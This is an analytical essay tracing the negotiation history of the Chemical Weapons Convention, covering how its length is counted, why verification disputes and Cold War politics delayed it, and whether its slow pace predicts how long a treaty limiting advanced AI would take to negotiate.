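# The Chemical Weapons Convention's long negotiation as a warning about how long an AI treaty would take

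## The negotiation from 1968 to 1997 and how its length is counted

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have under international inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Nearly every state has joined. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*, count 193 parties and four countries that remain outside. The treaty also has a reputation for having been slow to negotiate. Bothe (2011), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a legal note for the United Nations, wrote that the negotiations lasted more than twenty years, and many other accounts give similar figures.

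Writers on AI have taken up the CWC as a precedent. It appeals to those who want governments to limit advanced AI by treaty, because it covers a whole class of weapons and opens private factories to inspectors. But it is discouraging if AI changes within months and treaties take decades. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why competing firms and states fail to restrain themselves, contrasts the decades available for chemical arms control, which it dates from 1925 to 1993, with the far shorter time it predicts for AI. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and worry about a weapon "improving faster than any diplomatic process can track". An essay from the Hoover Institution concludes from the same treaty that strong institutions can make a legal ban effective, and argues that governments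 should write the law on AI weapons before a catastrophe. How far the precedent supports pessimism depends a good deal on which years one counts.

### What the 1925 Geneva Protocol left open

A treaty on chemical weapons already existed when the talks began. Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, up to 100,000 of them fatal, and on 17 June 1925 a conference under the League of Nations adopted the Geneva Protocol. It bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to develop, make, store and transfer them. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that some forty states also attached reservations. These let a state answer a gas attack with gas, and some limited the promise to other parties, so most governments came to read the protocol as a ban on first use. Many countries at the 1925 conference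 would not accept a ban on production, and a British draft of 1933 that would have outlawed development failed along with the League's disarmament conference, which recessed in 1936 and never met again.

The Geneva Protocol also shows why a treaty can have more than one date. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and ratifies it to give its binding consent, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force, and so starts to bind the states that have ratified it, once it meets the condition set in its own text, usually a number of ratifications. The United States proposed the protocol's ban on use in 1925. The protocol entered into force in February 1928, but the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

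### An agenda item, three drafts and a private channel, 1968 to 1980

States negotiated the CWC in a disarmament committee in Geneva that changed its name three times. It was the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament from 1962, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament from 1969, the Committee on Disarmament from 1979, and the Conference on Disarmament from 1984. By 1989 it had 40 member states and met for around six months of the year. It made decisions by consensus, so any member could block one.

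American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam had revived concern about chemical warfare, and in 1968 the committee put the subject on its agenda under the heading of non-nuclear measures, on 15 August according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Britain proposed in the same year to deal with biological weapons separately, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Many states feared that a chemical treaty would now never follow. As a concession to them, Article IX of the biological treaty committed its parties to continue negotiating about chemical weapons "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement". Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, notes that agreement took another twenty years.

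States proposed draft treaties early in the negotiation. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies tabled one that simply adapted the biological treaty to chemicals. It banned development, production and stockpiling and required destruction, but it had no international inspections. A state with a complaint could consult the other parties and, as a last resort, go to the UN Security Council. Japan's 1974 draft was a framework for a ban that would be partial at first. Parties could temporarily exempt certain chemicals, and the exemptions would shrink as verification methods improved. Britain's 1976 draft required states to make declarations as soon as they signed, created a Consultative Committee to oversee compliance, and provided for inspectors to visit sites to confirm that nobody was making the weapons. It did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

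Delegations bargained little over these texts. Until 1980 the committee discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings and informal consultations. Delegations submitted about sixty working papers between 1972 and 1978, but no formal group existed to turn them into a treaty. Bernauer concludes that until 1979 governments pursued the matter neither systematically nor with the necessary determination.

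The more productive work went on elsewhere, between the two states with the largest stockpiles, the United States and the Soviet Union. They announced in July 1974 that they would consult on a joint initiative, began talks in August 1976, and ended them in July 1980 as relations soured. The committee had based most of its finished treaties on joint American and Soviet drafts, so a joint draft would have carried great weight, but the talks never produced one. In reports to the committee in 1979 and 1980, however, the two governments agreed that the ban should be comprehensive, which seemed to settle the question that Japan's draft had raised. By Kenyon's account, they also agreed on many key provisions of the eventual treaty. These included the ten-year period for destroying stockpiles, the single small plant in which a state may make the most dangerous chemicals, and a voluntary version of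 challenge inspection. In a challenge inspection, a party that suspects another of a breach demands a short-notice inspection of a site.

### The rolling text, 1980 to 1992

On 17 March 1980 the committee set up an Ad Hoc Working Group on Chemical Weapons. The group began by drawing up elements that a treaty would need, 18 in 1981 and 24 in 1982. In 1984 it became an Ad Hoc Committee, with a mandate to conduct "the full and complete process of negotiations" and work out the convention, "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to delete the last phrase because it suggested a lack of commitment. The United States in particular refused, and the phrase was still in the mandate at the end of 1989.

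The United States had meanwhile supplied the most influential draft, which Vice-President George Bush presented in Geneva on 18 April 1984. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but delegates used its structure for their common working draft.

That working draft, the rolling text, bound nobody, and the negotiators updated it at the end of each annual session. Wording that every delegation accepted appeared without brackets. Rival proposals, or wording that even one delegation opposed, could go into square brackets, and footnotes recorded reservations. A new provision often began in a working group's informal paper, moved into a second appendix of the annual report, and later passed into the rolling text; each inclusion required consensus. This system let delegates keep what they had agreed from one year to the next and see what remained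 to be settled. Kenyon traces the rolling text to the end of the 1983 session, while Bernauer dates its basic structure to 1984. The August 1989 version had twenty articles, and the finished treaty has twenty-four, on 27 pages, with another 76 pages of annexes.

In January 1989 France, which keeps the official records of the Geneva Protocol, hosted a conference in Paris to give the talks a political push. Representatives of 149 states called for the convention to be concluded quickly. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, called for a target date and for the Conference on Disarmament to sit continuously if necessary. Australia put forward a complete compromise text on 19 March 1992. On 22 June the German chairman of the negotiating committee, Adolph Ritter von Wagner, issued another, with his own wording for the major issues still open, and on 7 August he offered a package of changes. The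 Conference on Disarmament approved the text on 3 September 1992, more than three and a half years after the Paris conference, and sent it to the United Nations. Its annual report (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) described the year as exceptional because its other subsidiary bodies had cut back their work so that delegates could finish the convention.

### From agreed text to binding treaty

The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by consensus on 30 November 1992, with 145 countries sponsoring the resolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it during the three-day meeting there. It would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after opening for signature. In October 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's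 *Chemical Arms Draft Took 20 Years* gave January 1995 as the earliest it could take effect.

The CWC actually entered into force more than two years after that, on 29 April 1997, with 87 parties. Hungary had deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996. The American government had submitted the treaty to the Senate in November 1993 and, after a long fight there, ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Russia, which had inherited the largest stockpile, did not ratify until November 1997. Entry into force came four years and three months after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty's own terms accounted for two of those years, and slow ratification for the rest.

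In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission built up the new inspection body and completed tasks the negotiators had left unfinished, as Walker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, recalls from his years in the British Foreign Office. Kenyon adds that hard bargaining over the details of inspecting weapons sites continued through this period and into the OPCW's first days. The September 1992 text was therefore not quite final.

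The treaty allowed ten years to destroy the weapons, or fifteen in certain circumstances, but inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile only in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect. Countries had by then destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. That total includes only the weapons that governments admitted to having. Walker points to Syria's repeated use of chemical weapons as a threat to the whole treaty.

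### Twelve, twenty or twenty-four years

Writers disagreed about the length of the negotiation almost as soon as it ended. Spring's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a hostile assessment written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, in September 1992, counted 23 years. A month later, The Christian Science Monitor reported 20 years of talks. UNODA's *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, gives 12 years. The figures differ because they all count to the 1992 text but start from different events.

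| From | To | Time | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925 | Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | 67 years | Awareness of the problem, with a ban on use already in place |
| Agenda item, 15 August 1968 | Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | 24 years | Awareness and talk, then bargaining |
| Pledge in the biological treaty, 10 April 1972 | Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | 20 years 5 months | Talk under a formal promise, then bargaining |
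| Working group, 17 March 1980 | Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | 12 years 5 months | Organised work on the contents of a treaty |
| Mandate to negotiate, 1984 | Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | About 8 years | Bargaining over a common text |
| Agreed text, 3 September 1992 | Entry into force, 29 April 1997 | 4 years 8 months | Signature, ratification and preparation |
| Entry into force, 29 April 1997 | Last declared stockpile destroyed, July 2023 | 26 years | Carrying the treaty out |

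Spring's figure fits a start in 1969, when he says the United Nations formed the Conference on Disarmament. The committee had existed since 1962 and only changed its name in 1969, and chemical weapons had reached its agenda in 1968. Walker counts some twenty years from April 1972, which he describes as discussions followed by bilateral and then multilateral negotiations. ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, describes the period as nearly 20 years of negotiations within the Conference on Disarmament, which is an overstatement because the conference had no group to negotiate in for the first eight of those years. The shorter count starts once such a group existed. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban* says that negotiations began in 1980. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* is consistent with this, since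 it puts the start of talks on a fuller treaty more than fifty years after 1925.

The span in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, 1925 to 1993, is the hardest to defend. The paper presents it as the time between the emergence of chemical weapons and their control, but 1925 is the date of a treaty that controlled them. Large-scale gas warfare began at Ypres in April 1915, and governments had already banned gas projectiles at The Hague in 1899. A ban on possession, with inspectors to check it, came only in the 1990s.

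The counts from 1980 and 1984 seem the most useful for judging how long governments need once they start writing such a treaty. The eight-year count from 1984 probably understates the work involved, because the negotiators started with a decade of working papers and with provisions that the United States and the Soviet Union had already worked out. It also overstates the time they spent meeting, since sessions took up about six months a year and the eight years therefore included something like four years of formal meetings. The claim of "more than twenty years" depends on counting from 1968 or 1972, and nearly twelve of the 24 years after the agenda item had passed before the working group first met.

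## Why agreement took so long and what ended the delay

For most of the 1970s the Geneva committee had little to bargain over, because its members disagreed on whether to allow foreign inspectors. Western governments demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected them completely and said the West wanted them for spying. The neutral and non-aligned states proposed a system built on declarations. Kenyon regards this disagreement as the main obstacle of the period.

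The dates are consistent with the official explanation that disagreement over verification delayed the treaty. The Soviet bloc proposed a ban without international inspections in 1972, and the West turned it down. But Bernauer treats the arguments about verification "with some skepticism", because armed forces thought chemical weapons useful and did not want to give them up. The motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that distrusts its rival and a government that wants to keep its own weapons can both insist on inspections that the rival will refuse.

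The Soviet position softened in stages. In 1982 Moscow accepted regular inspections of stockpile destruction and of the single small plant that each state could keep. In February 1984 it agreed to the continuous presence of inspectors at destruction sites. Moscow conceded fairly little in these steps, because the inspections would affect only states that owned chemical weapons, and only at sites dedicated to those weapons. It still would not allow inspectors into ordinary chemical factories, and it still wanted the right to refuse a challenge inspection.

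### Challenge inspection from the American draft to the final rules

The American draft of April 1984 gave the host no right to refuse inspection at government sites. As Bernauer describes it, a state would get 48 hours' notice, and a five-member panel that included both superpowers would decide whether to launch the inspection. At other sites, chiefly private factories, the host could refuse. This distinction reflected the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It would have exposed a state-owned industry to inspection far more than a private one. In April 1986 Washington extended mandatory inspection to private firms that supplied the government, but Moscow wanted all private plants included.

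Britain proposed a compromise in 1986. A state could turn inspectors away in exceptional circumstances if it offered another way to show it was complying, such as letting them watch the site from outside or take samples around it. Bernauer thinks this made it easier for the Soviet Union to change its position in August 1987, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the conference that his country would accept mandatory challenge inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union soon went further than the British proposal and accepted inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no alternatives to full access.

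That made agreement harder, because American officials now had to consider inspectors arriving at their own secret sites. A review in Washington raised the fear that inspectors would see military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Stealth aircraft had only just emerged from years of secret development. Negotiators had also realized that inspecting only government sites would miss much of the industry that could make the weapons. Notes of a 1991 conference in the Meselson Archive (2025), the papers of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, call challenge inspection "a Western problem" and attribute it to American reluctance to stand by the 1984 proposal. A memo from the Bush years, also in the Meselson Archive, says that the administration still had no specific negotiating position and that this was severely slowing the talks.

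Britain tried to save the idea by holding six practice inspections at its own highly sensitive sites. In 1990 it proposed rules for "managed access", under which the host lets inspectors in but may hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan built further safeguards into a joint proposal, which some delegates saw as a retreat. According to Hansard (1991), the British parliamentary record, a member asked that July whether the government still supported inspections anytime, anywhere and without right of refusal. The minister replied carefully, saying only that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be an essential element of the treaty.

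Other governments remained far apart. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992), the chairman's commentary on his June 1992 draft, records that some would give a host country only a few hours to prepare for inspectors, while others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and that someone had suggested six months. One group would have let the host restrict inspectors, in exceptional cases, to flying over the site.

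Under the final rules, which Kenyon sets out, a party can name any site, public or private, and draw a perimeter around it. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three quarters of all its members vote to stop it, so an abstention helps the challenger. Once the inspectors land, the host may propose a different perimeter. The two sides have 24 hours to agree on one, and the host decides if they can't. The inspectors should reach the perimeter within 36 hours of landing, and they negotiate access inside it with the host. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

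Kenyon expects political pressure to keep hosts from abusing these rights. The Meselson Archive's *Wilton Park Arms Control Seminars, III* (1992), notes of a seminar held that September, refers to the "weakened challenge provisions". Compared with the American draft of 1984, the treaty reaches more places and gives the host more ways to limit what inspectors see. Reaching these terms took five years from the Soviet acceptance, and for much of that time the hesitation came from Western governments.

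### Defining the weapon and inspecting an industry

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now an industrial material, and thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and printing ink. A list of forbidden substances would therefore ban legitimate uses and miss any agent that chemists had yet to discover.

The negotiators got round this by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, police work or protection against gas. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), points out that this adds an objective test to the question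 of intent. A state cannot plausibly claim to hold hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent for medical research. The definition also covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it as a weapon.

Inspectors still need to know where to look, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, graded by risk. The schedules grew out of a 1985 Swedish proposal.

| Schedule | What it holds | Main limit or trigger |
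|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents made as weapons, and their key precursors, with almost no peaceful use: nerve agents, mustard gases, ricin | One small plant per state, making at most one tonne a year in total |
| 2 | Precursors and some agents with limited civilian use, such as thiodiglycol | Plants declare their activity above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Former weapons and precursors that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

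Delegates argued longest about factories that made none of these chemicals but could switch to them. They considered adding a fourth schedule or listing suspicious production processes. The final treaty requires plants to be declared if they make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspections of these plants would begin only in the fourth year, unless member states decided otherwise before then. The chairman had concluded that nobody could settle such practical questions in advance. The Conference on Disarmament note also says that the difference between a "plant" and a "plant site" acquired "a surprising political prominence" and led to some of the most intractable problems.

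Companies worried about their trade secrets, so the treaty includes a confidentiality annex, requires production figures only in wide ranges, provides for agreements that fix in advance how inspectors will work at a particular site, and caps yearly inspections for the lower-risk plants. Industry leaders wanted the public to see them supporting the ban, and the talks with them reached a high point at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. Moss's doctoral thesis, *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2001), directly addresses why the negotiation took so long and lists the slowness to involve industry as one of five causes. Moss finds that companies were far more supportive than governments seem to have realised.

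Most of this technical work came late. The talks turned towards industry in 1987, and many countries held trial inspections in their own factories in time to report on them in 1989. Technical difficulties help explain why the text was not ready soon after the Soviet change, but they can hardly explain the delay in the 1970s, when delegations had not yet agreed that inspectors would visit factories at all.

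### Reserve stocks, tear gas, abandoned shells and the package of 1992

States also disagreed over whether some could keep chemical weapons while others destroyed theirs. France proposed in 1987 that every party could hold, and even produce, a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of agent during the ten-year destruction period. Almost every other delegation objected, and France withdrew the idea in September 1988. A year later President Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of American stocks within eight years of the treaty's start, but to keep the rest until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that Washington also reserved the right, until May 1991, to answer a gas attack with chemical weapons. Covington, a US Army colonel writing during the talks, said they had been stagnant for several years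 because of disagreements over retaliation, reserve stocks and challenge inspection.

Tear gas and herbicides were difficult to negotiate because the United States had used both in Vietnam. The American draft of 1984 exempted riot control agents, and the United States argued that they could be more humane than bullets, for instance in rescuing the crew of a downed aircraft. Most governments that had taken a position held that the Geneva Protocol already banned such chemicals in war, according to an editorial in the Meselson Archive (1992). The chairman feared a new generation of "non-lethal" chemical arms that nobody could tell apart from the old kind. In the week before he issued his draft, delegations came close to consensus on letting police use riot control agents while banning them "as a method of warfare". Herbicides were mentioned only in the preamble. The United States would not accept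 more, partly because a ban would help those who said that its defoliation of Vietnam had been illegal.

China wanted Japan to deal with the chemical weapons that Japanese forces had left in China in 1945. The Conference on Disarmament (1992) lists a Chinese paper from February 1992 that gives information about these weapons. Many delegations thought that the state where the weapons were should destroy them, and others replied that this would punish the victim. The treaty puts the main burden, including the cost, on the state that abandoned the weapons.

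Negotiators left the wording on tear gas and herbicides in brackets for years, then settled it within weeks. This suggests that delegations were holding such points back for the final bargain, and that the disputes did little to delay agreement.

In February 1992, Russia said it could not guarantee that it would destroy its stockpile within ten years. The chairman, von Wagner, kept the ten-year deadline but allowed a slower start and, as a last resort, an extension. In his June draft, he proposed his own solutions to the issues that still lacked consensus: some details of challenge inspection, the monitoring of unlisted chemical plants, export controls, and the placement of certain chemicals on the schedules. He presented the text as a single package, so that a government that disliked one article could find compensation in another.

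Von Wagner also reversed the effect of the consensus rule. Normally a single objection kept a passage in brackets, which marked it as not agreed. He proposed that delegates could change the new draft only by consensus, so a single objection would now keep a passage in the text. Moss calls this something of a coup and suspects that delegates agreed without quite seeing what it implied. A state could still block the whole treaty, but it would have had to do so openly and alone. Developing countries also resented the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western states that restricted chemical exports. As a further concession, its members promised to review those controls with the aim of lifting them for states that complied fully with the treaty.

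### The biological treaty as a comparison

The same committee had shown that it could work fast. Britain tabled a draft Biological Weapons Convention in 1969, the Soviet bloc dropped its opposition to a separate biological treaty in March 1971, the UN General Assembly commended the text that December, and states began signing in April 1972. The treaty has 15 articles, fills less than four pages and provides for no inspections. The General Assembly endorsed it nine months after the Soviet change of position. For chemical weapons, the equivalent Soviet change came in August 1987, and an endorsed text took more than five years.

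Leaving out verification clearly saved time, but it was not the only difference. The United States had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and promised to destroy its stocks. Armies thought these weapons too unpredictable to be much use in battle, so Western governments reasoned that a cheat would gain little. Low military value made the weapons easier to give up and made inspections seem unnecessary, so one comparison cannot show how much time each effect saved.

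Later events undermined that reasoning. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of it, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. That year, some delegations in Geneva wanted to keep botulinum toxin on the chemical schedules because the biological treaty had no means of checking compliance. Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme. Still, the West could probably have had a chemical treaty without verification in the early 1970s, and the biological treaty's record suggests that it would have been worth much less than the one signed in 1993.

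### What ended the delay

Iraq's use of gas against Iran first made the talks urgent, but it did not bring the main parties closer on inspection. In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed attacks with mustard gas and nerve agent, and the American draft followed in April. Moss judges from the conference records that the treaty had been something of an academic exercise until then. But Bernauer calls progress in 1984 and 1985 modest, and agreement was still eight years away. The spread of chemical weapons also gave some governments a reason to arm. France considered building a modern chemical arsenal, and the United States began final assembly of new chemical shells in December 1987.

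Change in the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev brought the parties closer and removed a larger obstacle than any other event did. Moss gives it the most weight. In 1987 the Soviet government admitted that it had chemical weapons, said that it had stopped making them, and showed a military chemical site to representatives of about fifty countries. It also accepted challenge inspection that year.

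It is harder to credit the two American-Soviet accords with ending the delay. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their weapons and later to check it by inspection. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. These agreements probably built trust, but the 1990 accord also wrote the idea of a reserve stock into a signed agreement, by allowing each side to keep 500 tonnes until a special conference decided whether to go to zero. The US government's audit office reported that by September 1991 the accord's first steps were behind schedule and the two sides had still not agreed on inspection procedures (GAO 1991).

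In the Gulf War of early 1991, American and allied troops faced an Iraqi army that had recently used gas. On 13 May, Bush said that "stark events" had reinforced his belief in a ban (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He committed the United States to giving up any use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the treaty took effect, and dropped its demand for a reserve. Kenyon says that this settled the argument over stockpiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* remarked at the time that Washington was partly removing obstacles it had created. Negotiators reached agreement less than sixteen months after Bush's announcement. Moss estimates that without his call for continuous sessions, they could not have done so before 1996.

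### How much of the delay was technical

The delay in the twelve years before the working group met was almost entirely political. Between 1980 and 1987 delegates made progress on definitions and on the structure of the treaty, but drafting alone could not have produced a text that both blocs would sign. From 1987 to 1991 the delay was both political and technical, because Washington was undecided on challenge inspection and reserve stocks while specialists were still working out how to inspect factories. Negotiators spent most of the last sixteen months bargaining.

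On that reading, the inherently difficult work might account for about five of the 24 years, most of them after 1987. This is a rough guess that leaves out useful earlier drafting and includes time when specialists were waiting for their governments. The upper limit is about twelve years, the time from the first working group to the agreed text. Von Wagner's own account tends to support the political explanation. He wrote that success had seemed within reach since the mid-1980s, but that a real sense of urgency had developed only in the previous year.

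We cannot tell from the record how fast the specialists would have worked if determined governments had backed them from the start, or how often a government raised a technical objection because it did not want to decide. The end of the Cold War, the Gulf War and the American change of policy all came within about two years, so we also cannot tell how long the talks would have lasted if one of them had not happened.

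## The argument that an AI treaty would come too late

The pessimistic argument from this history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The CWC took about two decades to negotiate.
2. A treaty limiting advanced AI would be about as hard to negotiate.
3. AI dangerous enough to need such a treaty may arrive much sooner than that.
4. So a treaty that governments began to negotiate now would come too late.

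The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that one negotiation is a fair guide to how long the next will take, and the second is that a treaty is worth little if it arrives after the technology it limits. The CWC came 77 years after the first large gas attack, but governments still destroyed their declared stockpiles under it. Delay would matter more for AI if AI could cause large-scale, irreversible harm.

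In a more modest version of the argument, the conclusion is only that nobody should expect much from a treaty soon, or that governments should start talking early because talks are slow. The first conclusion may lead someone to work on other things, but an early start requires work on the treaty now.

David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, argues for starting early because international coordination is slow. Manheim says people who think fully general AI is a decade away should already worry that it is late to begin. In Manheim's view, governments that share a clear goal can start negotiating before they settle the rules and work out the details as they go, as they did over decades of nuclear treaties. Manheim contrasts this with the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021. Governments never agreed on its purpose, and Manheim thinks it commits them to almost nothing.

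### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone seems to have published the strong version of this argument with the CWC's negotiating time as evidence. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, by Ali Dasdan, comes closest. It compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions, including time. It gives a long span between emergence and control for chemical weapons, and the years from 1942 to 1968 for nuclear weapons. Modern deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, emerged around 2012, and the paper cites expert surveys that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within roughly two decades. This comparison concerns how much warning governments get, and Dasdan does not measure how long they spent negotiating. Dasdan puts more weight on a different obstacle, which is that nobody can separate military AI from the AI that drives economies.

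Others who take the CWC as a model for AI mostly ignore how long it took to negotiate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) studies the treaty's purpose, powers and governance, and how it handles states that break the rules. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher cites the chemical weapons ban as evidence that governments have done comparable things before.

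Writers who worry about slow diplomacy tend to conclude only that governments should start soon, and they often draw on treaties other than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* points out that governments held climate summits for 21 years before they signed the Paris Agreement, and concludes that they should start work on an AI agreement at their next AI summit. Brookings' *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* calls for rules before armed forces build AI into their planning, and mentions the chemical treaty among its precedents. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a Canadian proposal, recommends adopting a general treaty as soon as possible and improving it later, citing a small chance that AI will pose global-scale risks within a few years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*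 (2025) accepts that governments would need time to develop the necessary measures, so it lists steps they could begin immediately.

### One negotiation is not a rate

Scholars were slow to collect data on how long treaties take. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, said that systematic work was seriously lacking and introduced a dataset of 170 agreements, recording how long each negotiation took, who made the first proposal and how many states were involved. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then analysed 168 agreements and found that a first proposal from an intergovernmental organisation lengthened negotiations on security and shortened those on other subjects. If governments treat AI as a security matter, this finding is a mild warning against leaving the first proposal to a UN body. Lewis (2026),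 in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, also advises against starting at the UN, arguing that every additional participant makes agreement harder.

In a 2023 forecast for Rethink Priorities, a research group, Oliver Guest used Simonelli's data to calculate that multilateral agreements since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature. The average was 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power had proposed. On the same measure, the CWC took about 21 years, from the Soviet draft of 1972 to the signing in January 1993, roughly seven times the general average. Adding one 21-year agreement to a set of 170 that average 2.9 years would raise the average only to about 3.0.

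The CWC is therefore an unusually slow case, and its length alone is weak evidence about the next treaty. The average is not obviously a better guide, since it includes agreements that required little of their parties. A closer comparison may be START, the 1991 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces under detailed verification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as perhaps the closest existing agreement to the kind it discusses. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The estimate can thus be about three years, nine or twenty-one, depending on the comparison.

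### Guest's estimate of four years

Guest forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for training AI systems, meant to prevent a catastrophe from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Guest started with five reference classes and weighted each by how relevant it seemed.

| Reference class | What the clock measures | Weight | Mean years | Weight × mean |
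|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms | Formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the inspection agreement's entry into force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
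| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to 4.54, which Guest reports as 4.5 years. The inspection agreements supply about two fifths of that total from one fifth of the weight. They are also timed differently from the others, starting when a country has already joined the main treaty and continuing past signature. Without them, the contributions add up to 2.66, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.8 gives about 3.3 years. But an AI agreement would need inspection arrangements too, which is some reason to include them.

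Simonelli's data gets half the weight, and the last class is a subset of the one above it. Guest acknowledges that this overlap makes the results look less spread out than they should.

Guest then lowered the estimate to about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight, mainly because leaders afraid of a catastrophe would probably hurry more than the negotiators of past agreements had. But Guest also thought they might deliberately go slowly while they learned which safety measures work. The four years run from the moment of alarm, which Guest defines as the point when concern about extreme risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible. Guest expected talks to start within months of that point.

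### What the averages leave out

All five classes contain only concluded agreements, so they omit talks that collapsed or are still going on. A list compiled in 1990 would have left out the CWC, which nobody had yet signed. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that governments eventually make, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

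A dataset of signed agreements would omit the current talks on autonomous weapons, which states have held in Geneva since 2014. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states would work until September on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations. In November governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Their experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether the result will be binding. Even if the experts finish on time, about fourteen years will have passed since the first discussions.

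Counting from the start of formal talks or from a first proposal also misses earlier work. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, examined ten arms control treaties, and concluded that most such treaties are "decades in the making". Officials and specialists spend years working out definitions and verification methods, then wait for a political situation in which governments can use them. Bennett heads a passage on the CWC "Flawless timing", which makes sense for a treaty known for its slowness if the delay was mostly a wait for the Cold War to end. The ten treaties also leave out failures, since Bennett chose them partly for high membership and good compliance.

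The post-war averages may also be out of date. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If governments have become less willing to accept inspectors, estimates based on earlier decades will understate how long a verified AI treaty would take.

Guest's estimate rests on an even larger assumption, that alarm has already led to serious talks. Guest put the chance of that at about 40 per cent, even if the public and policymakers in both countries were alarmed and people worried about AI risk pushed hard. The figure combined a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70 per cent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The chemical talks are a reason for some caution about the four years as well. Iraq's use of gas had alarmed governments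 by 1984, but they took more than eight more years to reach agreement.

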